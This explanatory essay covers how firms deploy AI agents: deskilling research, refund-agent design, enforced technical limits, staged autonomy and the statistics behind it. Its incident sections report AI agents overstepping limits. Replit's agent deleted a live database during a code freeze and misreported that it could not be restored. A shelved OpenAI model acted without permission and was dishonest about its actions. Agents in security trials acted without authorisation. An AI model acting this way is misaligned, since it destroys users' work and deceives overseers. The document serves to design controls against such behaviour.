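The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

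According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected AI to affect experienced doctors less.

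This was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the detection rate should have risen, which makes the fall more striking. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

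A later Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
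| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change from before AI to after AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may be temporary, because the Polish doctors did their examinations without AI during a period when they were still using it in others. Perhaps the experienced Norwegians lost nothing because they never relied on the software, which didn't improve their results. The inexperienced doctors were learning throughout, which could hide a loss, and some did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

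*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. For a firm, however, the Polish situation is the more relevant of the two, because when an agent fails, the clerks who take over will have been relying on it until then. Their skills might recover after a few months without it, but the firm needs those skills immediately.

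### Learning a skill with AI help

Experiments with programmers have tested whether people who use AI acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored about 50% and the others about 65%. (Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, reports 67% for the second group and a gap of 17%, but the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

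Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as those without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the better programmers were more likely to ask only about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

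In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a programming task, compared with 69% for those without. On a quiz about the material, the students with AI scored 41% and those without scored 53%. When tested again two days later, they scored 39% and 52%, so the students with AI had learned less but did not forget faster.

A third experiment suggests that people may also give up more easily after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available for the first 12. After losing access without warning, the GPT-5 users did worse on the last three problems and were less persistent than those who had worked without it.

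Other results are more reassuring. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that using AI did not worsen people's answers to follow-up questions without it, and that less educated participants did slightly better. But the questions were about the task they had just done, which is an easier test than a new task. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program and found no significant effect on exam results (*g* = 0.14, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47). That average is hard to interpret because three of the studies let the AI group use AI in the exam.

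These results are all short-term, and according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), experiments of this kind do not establish lasting loss of skill. But they do cast doubt on the idea that directing an agent protects a person from deskilling. The programmers who let the assistant write everything were, in a sense, directing it, because they decided what they wanted, yet they learned little about the work.

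### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period each shift. The retailer could have each of its three reviewers decide ten ordinary refunds a day without the agent. Those 30 cases would take two hours and cost $120. If reviewers get 4% of them wrong, compared with 2% for the agent, the extra errors would add $48, bringing the total to $168 a day, or about $42,000 over 250 working days. The reviewers have about one spare hour between them, so the retailer would also need more staff or fewer escalated cases.

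A quicker version uses cases the agent has already escalated. The reviewer writes down her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. She has to spend four minutes on the case anyway, so the practice adds almost no time, but it doesn't cover the ordinary cases she would need to handle if the agent were stopped.

In medicine, practising without AI can harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, doctors practising without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100 examinations. The practice may also do no harm, since a trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from the software.

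If Bainbridge's hands-on periods are impractical, she recommends simulators. A refund simulator can simply use old cases with known outcomes, which puts no customer at risk. But simulators can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems as well as the right response to each known fault.

Firms may find it hard to make people work without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. A clerk with a long queue has even more reason to use AI than these participants had.

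Showing reviewers how often they accept a recommendation without opening the evidence might help them check more carefully. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested similar feedback with 704 people practising fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Some regularly saw messages about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of requesting a full answer and raised the odds of a correct answer in the later test by about half. Awarding more points for working without help had no detectable effect. The experiment tested fractions in a single session, so the results may not carry over to months of office work.

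The retailer will also eventually need someone to replace the head of refunds. If it no longer hires many clerks, it could have her successor work as a clerk for three months. At 35 hours a week and $60 an hour, that costs about $27,000, less the value of the cases the successor decides. Forrester reports that Accenture has cut the time it takes new junior staff to become productive from six months to two weeks. That may be good for Accenture's clients, but the programming experiments show that people can be productive with AI before they understand the work.

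### Choosing between approval and direction

Case approval suits decisions in which an error would be serious and a reviewer can recognise it before it takes effect. Direction suits large numbers of decisions whose results the firm can measure soon and whose errors it can undo. Many processes include both kinds of decision and need both roles. If an error would be serious and permanent, and a reviewer could not recognise it in time, neither role is enough and the firm should not let the agent make that decision.

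| Decision | Can a reviewer recognise an error in time? | Can the firm measure results soon and undo errors? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | Yes, but a review costs more than it saves | Yes | Direction |
| Large refunds and damaged goods | Usually, if she sees the evidence | Partly | Approval, within a process that someone directs |
| Reorders under an existing supplier contract | Yes, but there are too many | Yes, if the firm can cancel or resell | Direction, with caps on quantity and price |
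| New supplier contracts | Yes, with time and legal help | No | Approval |
| Dismissals | Only if she investigates | No | A manager decides; the agent gathers records |

The low-cost retailer needs both roles for refunds. The head of refunds directs the agent, and the reviewers decide the cases it escalates. The luxury retailer relies more on case-by-case decisions, but someone still has to direct the agent that approves its simplest returns.

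Supplier contracts divide in a similar way. Suppose the retailer places 2,000 small reorders a month and signs 12 new contracts a year. If the agent orders 50 suitcases too many, the buying department will notice within weeks and can order fewer next time. But if the agent accepts a clause that commits the retailer to one supplier for five years, the monthly figures may look fine until a competing supplier offers a lower price. A buyer and a lawyer can find that clause before anyone signs. The agent can compare offers and negotiate within a price range, but a person should sign new contracts.

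Dismissals are the clearest case against relying on direction. The firm never finds out how a worker it dismissed would have performed, so it cannot identify most wrong dismissals from its results. The law may also require a person's involvement, as in California. Someone should still lead the process by deciding which records the agent may collect and checking whether dismissals fall mostly on one group of workers. But the manager who makes the decision should talk to the worker and read the records before she sees any score or recommendation. If the firm dismisses five people a year and she spends an eight-hour day on each, at $100 an hour, this costs $4,000 a year.

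## Enforcing the boundary and moving it on evidence

An AI agent can ignore an instruction, so a firm that needs a limit to hold has to build it into the systems the agent uses. The firm can then let the agent do more in stages, as it handles more cases without errors. This takes more cases than people tend to expect, and the count starts again when the supplier changes the model. Limits at Replit and Amazon failed, Klarna chose to move one, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits.

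### A code freeze the agent could ignore

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI agent, which builds software from a customer's description. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database and then told him that he couldn't restore it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a backup existed. The app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

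The freeze was an instruction to a language model. An instruction is only one part of the conversation that affects what a model does, so it makes a forbidden action less likely but not impossible. Replit's agent still had permission to delete the database. According to heise online, Replit was also using a single database for preview, testing and production, so no limit kept a command that would have been harmless on test data from destroying live data.

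Replit's account supports this. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had begun separating the databases automatically, Tom's Hardware reports. He also said the company was working on a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without risking their code, which would turn the freeze into a technical limit. Customers can also restore a backup with one click, he said, according to NDTV. The separation and the backups protect customers even when the agent misreads their instructions.

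Instructions are still useful for things that permissions can't express, such as how courteously an agent treats a customer whose suitcase broke. Firms can rely on instructions for the quality of the work, but they should use technical limits, such as a payment system that blocks a $900 refund, to prevent losses they won't accept.

### Turning the mandate into technical limits

The low-cost retailer's refund agent already has a written mandate. Its engineers should ask what would happen if the agent tried to break each rule. If the agent logs in with a clerk's account, and clerks can change bank details, the system does not enforce the rule that the agent "may not change bank details."

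| Technical limit | For the refund agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account | Staff can tell its actions from a clerk's and can switch off the agent alone |
| Least necessary access | It can read orders and courier records but can't open bank details | A confused or manipulated agent can't misuse what it can't reach |
| Spending and rate caps | The payment system refuses any refund over $330, and more than 300 refunds an hour | A fault costs less before somebody notices |
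| Reversible actions | Refunds over $100 wait two hours before the money leaves | A clerk can cancel a wrong one |
| Logs | The payment system records every refund | Staff don't depend on the agent's own account |
| Stop switch | It cancels the agent's login | The agent can't continue, whatever it is trying to do |

Without the rate cap, an agent issuing refunds of $80 each could spend the whole daily budget of $210,000 in minutes. With the cap of 300 refunds an hour, that would take almost nine hours.

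Where the limit is enforced matters as much as its size. If a $330 cap is only in the agent's instructions, the agent can ignore it, as happened with Lemkin's freeze. The cap belongs in the payment system, and the agent's account must not be able to edit it. A stop button that only sends the agent a message asking it to stop has the same weakness. If the senior clerk cancels the agent's login at ten o'clock, she also needs to be able to hold the 40 refunds already due to go out by noon.

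These limits cap the damage an agent can do, but they don't detect errors within the cap, such as a wrong $80 refund. The firm still needs reviewers to check samples for those errors.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for agents that shop on a person's behalf, is a detailed example of a boundary that other systems enforce. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, which is using it as a starting point for standards on payments by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A "mandate" in AP2 is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised, in a form that a program can check. It is narrower than the page the head of refunds wrote.

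AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition trainers. The user wants the agent to buy them while she is away, so she signs two "open" mandates. One names the shoe and the shop. The other limits the payment to $200, allows only that shop as payee, and expires after an hour. She signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. Both mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

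The agent later finds the shoes at $199, and the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. A cryptographic fingerprint ties both mandates to the basket. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the firm that supplies the payment details, such as a card token, checks the price and the payee. If either check fails, the agent gets a signed rejection. If the price rose to $201, the payment would fail, whatever reason the agent had for exceeding the $200 limit.

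AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code to make these checks, and treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the available limits, which also include a total budget, a maximum number of payments and a range of dates. If a shop cannot tell whether a purchase meets the user's conditions, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets it escalate the decision by returning an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

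The shopping agent drafts the mandates from its conversation with the user, so if it misunderstands her and she signs without reading, the checks will enforce the wrong limits. AP2 also makes the agent responsible for not using one open mandate for two different purchases, even though the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. A cautious payment firm would keep its own record of which mandates an agent has used.

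Engineers should test every limit by trying to exceed it, because confusing the units can make a limit far too low or too high. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50. A program that read this as cents would block anything over about a dollar. Reading 10,050 cents as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit.

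The retailer can copy the main idea without adopting AP2. The head of refunds signs the limits, the payment system checks each refund against them, and nothing the agent writes can change the result.

### Widening autonomy in stages

Suppose the retailer now wants the agent to handle refunds between $330 and $1,300, which its reviewers currently decide. The retailer could make this change in four stages.

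| Stage | What the agent does | What the retailer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Beside people | Records a decision that has no effect, while a reviewer decides without seeing it | How often they differ, and who is right |
| With approval | Proposes a decision that a reviewer must approve | Whether reviewers get the right evidence and catch planted errors |
| Alone on small cases | Decides claims up to $500, and clerks check a sample | How it does when nobody checks first |
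| Higher limits | Decides claims up to $800, then $1,300 | Whether its record holds for larger sums |

The first stage, in which the agent works beside people, gives cleaner evidence than the approval stage because the agent's and the person's answers don't influence each other. Skipping to approval would save work immediately, but automation bias will make the agent's record look better than its actual performance. When the agent and the reviewer disagree, a third person should decide the case from the evidence, since the reviewer may be the one who was wrong.

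A new limit can also change how much customers claim. If they find out that the retailer pays claims under $500 within minutes, some dishonest customers will ask for $499. The retailer should look closely at claims just below each new limit before raising it again.

A firm should also set the pass mark for each stage beforehand and count cases instead of weeks. Three months without a problem could mean 5,000 cases or 50. Programmers who switch on auto-approval in Claude Code as they get used to it are widening its autonomy by feel. That may be fine for someone who can undo a bad change in a minute, but it's a poor way to decide who gets $1,300.

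### How many clean cases are enough

The retailer can use the review formula to calculate the highest error rate it should accept from the agent. If a review costs $4 and reviewers catch 60% of errors, a $1,300 limit makes sense only if the agent is wrong in less than about 0.5% of these claims.

Suppose the agent gets n independent cases right in a row. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

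(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 600 | About 0.5% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

So the retailer needs about 600 error-free cases. An agent that gets nearly one in ten refunds wrong could still complete a pilot of 30 without an error.

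At its present error rate of 2% on large refunds, the agent would make about 12 mistakes in 600 cases, so it has to improve before it can pass. Even an agent that is wrong in only 0.1% of cases has just a 55% chance of completing 600 without an error, so a single error shouldn't end the test. With one error the bound is about 4.7/n, so the retailer needs a total of around 950 cases, and with two it needs about 1,260. The retailer should decide at the start how far it will extend the test. If it restarts the test after each failure instead, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

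The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they find only 60% of errors, 600 cases with no error found show that the error rate is below about 0.83% (0.5% ÷ 0.6). To show that it is below 0.5%, the retailer needs 1,000 such cases, which takes a little over eight days at 120 large refunds a day.

Those cases must also be independent. If 400 of the claims concern parcels in the same burnt lorry, the agent made much the same decision 400 times, so those claims should count as little more than one case.

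Finally, the rule limits how often errors happen but not how bad they are. Showing that disastrous errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases would take 300,000 cases without one, or about seven years of large refunds. The retailer can't wait that long, so it needs a technical limit on such losses however good the agent's record is.

### Errors over many steps

Widening an agent's autonomy can mean giving it longer tasks as well as larger sums of money to handle. If each step is 99% reliable and one mistake spoils the whole task, the agent completes a 20-step task correctly 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

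The refund agent gets 98% of its claims right. If a claim takes five steps, each step is about 99.6% reliable. The head of refunds might also want the agent to run a product recall, which takes 20 steps, from finding the buyers to claiming the money back from the manufacturer. At the same reliability per step, it would get only 92% of recalls right, so a good record on single claims is weak evidence of how well it would handle recalls.

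This arithmetic can understate an agent's reliability, because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. An agent that fixed half its errors before they did harm would complete 20 steps correctly 90% of the time and 50 steps 78% of the time. The arithmetic can also overstate reliability if the long task includes harder steps than the short one.

Testing whole tasks avoids both problems. To complete a 20-step task correctly 99% of the time, an agent needs 99.95% reliability per step, and showing that takes about 6,000 steps without an error. Testing whole tasks instead takes about 300 tasks without an error, which is also 6,000 steps, but it requires no assumption about how errors combine.

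Few firms will ever have 300 recalls to test on. For rare long tasks, a person should approve the plan and approve again just before any step that the firm can't undo.

### When the count starts again

A thousand good decisions are evidence only about the agent that made them and the kind of claim it handled. A new underlying model may behave differently, so it resets the count, and new instructions or tools can too. The retailer should ask the supplier for notice of updates and, if possible, keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

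Starting again needn't take another eight days, because the retailer can run the new model on 1,000 stored claims with known outcomes in an afternoon, without affecting any customer. It shouldn't use claims that engineers used to adjust the agent, since the agent may do well on those and badly on others. Stored claims also can't include anything new, so the agent should still work with approval for a short time.

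The cases an agent handles can change even if the agent doesn't. In January, many returns come from people who received a suitcase as a gift and never dealt with the shop. The retailer might also start selling headphones or open in Spain. Only the new kind of claim has to go back to an earlier stage, and the agent can keep its current limits for other claims.

Some changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, don't justify a new test of 1,000 cases. The retailer should list in advance which changes do, because a team that is about to miss a deadline will consider almost any change minor.

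### A newer model that was worse at keeping to its limits

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. It was better than the company's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's report, it was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it would proceed without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done.

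OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She also told the Journal that developers don't want a model that gives up at the first obstacle, but training it to persist can make it more likely to go outside its scope.

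Bounded autonomy works only if the agent stops at the boundary or something else stops it. If a firm relies on the model to stop, the model can become less reliable at stopping after an upgrade, even if it gets better at the work. The retailer should test separately whether the agent stops. It could give the agent 100 claims that the agent can't settle within its mandate and count how many it escalates. Even if the agent escalates all 100, it could still overstep in up to about 3% of such cases, so the payment system's caps have to stay.

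Another reason to keep logs outside the agent is that the model can be dishonest about what it has done. If an agent writes "I checked the courier's record", the courier system's log should show whether it did.

Agents may be most likely to overstep when something blocks them. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* describes cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' authorisation in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible to complete as configured, and some agents looked for other ways to complete them, including outside the intended boundaries. These were demanding tests of hacking ability, so the rate is weak evidence about refunds. But the refund agent will meet obstacles too. If the courier's records are down and it has to answer every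 customer the same day, it will be under pressure to guess. The retailer can reduce that pressure by not counting an escalated claim as a failure.

OpenAI has since used a technical limit itself, resuming training of its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Firms that switch to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, should start a new count, even though OpenAI was satisfied with its own tests.

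### Klarna lets customers ask for a person

Firms sometimes pull a boundary back without a dramatic failure. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used an AI assistant to handle two-thirds of its customer-service chats in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the average conversation had fallen from 11 minutes to two, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that Klarna expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

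In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to Fortune (2025). CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* quotes him as saying it was critical to be clear to customers that there would always be a human if they wanted one. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents, though some readers took Siemiatkowski's comments as the end of the company's experiment. ITPro reports that he later said the change didn't necessarily mean rehiring people en masse.

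The escalation rule was the limit that changed. Klarna promised that customers can have a person take their case even if the AI could have handled it. People presumably handled the other third of chats in 2024, so for some customers the promise may have clarified an existing option more than it added a new one.

By Siemiatkowski's account, Klarna had put too little weight on quality. The drop in repeat enquiries, its strongest early evidence of quality, could also reflect customers who gave up in frustration. The retailer could ask a sample of customers whether the agent solved their problem, and track how many ask for a person. It would also need enough staff to keep its promise of a person, which would cost $360 a day if an extra 3% of customers asked for one.

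### Amazon and the disputed sign-off

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours during one of them. The Financial Times then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. A whole class of changes would then need approval again.

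Amazon says the reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest more concern. According to a CNBC report cited by Roytburg, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a briefing, and only the earlier one named AI-assisted changes as a factor. Both sides could be partly right if Amazon added checks for critical systems that apply whether or not an engineer used AI. But it would be wrong to cite Amazon as definitely having introduced the sign-off rule.

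Amazon does admit to one missing limit, saying its systems allowed an engineer's error to have "broader impact than it should have". Releasing the change to 1% of shoppers first would have contained the damage, even if the bad advice had come from a colleague. A senior engineer's sign-off might not have helped, because a reviewer with a long queue of changes could have trusted the same wiki.

Amazon gave a similar explanation for a December 2025 interruption to one of its cloud services, which the Financial Times had blamed on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. The distinction may matter for Amazon's reputation, since it sells the tool, but it matters much less to a designer, because access controls are how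 a firm enforces the boundary. If those controls were too loose, they failed to limit access to the minimum necessary.

### Taking autonomy back

A firm should decide in advance what will make it withdraw an agent's autonomy. VentureBeat's surveys suggest that some firms became more cautious in the summer of 2026, but a general loss of confidence is a poor trigger because it can come long after damage has occurred, or when there has been none. People cannot follow every action of a fast agent. Everett Lupton, a lawyer quoted by UA.News, recommends that firms also have systems that automatically shut down an agent if it behaves unusually.

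The refund agent already stops at its spending caps. The retailer could add these triggers:

| Trigger | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to use something outside its access, even if the attempt fails | All payments stop until an engineer has read the log | The access system, automatically |
| The agent's account of a case contradicts the log | That type of claim goes back to approval | Any reviewer |
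| A day's sample of 100 cases contains five or more errors | The limit drops to its previous level | The clerk who checks the sample |
| The supplier changes the model | The agent works without effect until it passes on stored claims | The retailer's software, which checks the version before each run |
| A new kind of claim appears | That type goes to a person | The head of refunds or the senior clerk |
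| The responsible person leaves and nobody has replaced her | The agent stops | The managing director |

The threshold of five is based on the agent's usual error rate. If the agent makes errors in 2% of cases and the clerk finds 60% of them, a day's sample of 100 cases reveals 1.2 errors on average. The clerk would find five or more about twice in a working year even if the agent had not got worse. If the error rate rose to 8%, the clerk would reach five about every second day, so the retailer would usually know within two days. A threshold of three would detect the rise sooner, but it would give a false alarm on about one day in eight, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

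Most of these triggers reduce the agent's autonomy without switching it off. Reviewers couldn't keep up with the work if the agent stopped completely, but they might if only missing-parcel claims needed their approval again.

More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it. Besides the two people named in the mandate, the retailer could let any reviewer pause a type of claim for an hour, because reviewers are often the first to see something odd. An unnecessary pause delays some customers by an hour, and nobody should have to justify one made in good faith. Someone outside the department, such as the head of risk, should also be able to stop the agent, because the head of refunds is responsible for costs and may wait too long to give up the savings.

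Only the head of refunds should be able to restore the limit, and only after someone has found the cause. She can rerun the cases that went wrong, check that the agent now gets them right, and start a new count at the stage it fell back to. If the fault affected only missing-parcel claims, the agent keeps its limit for everything else.
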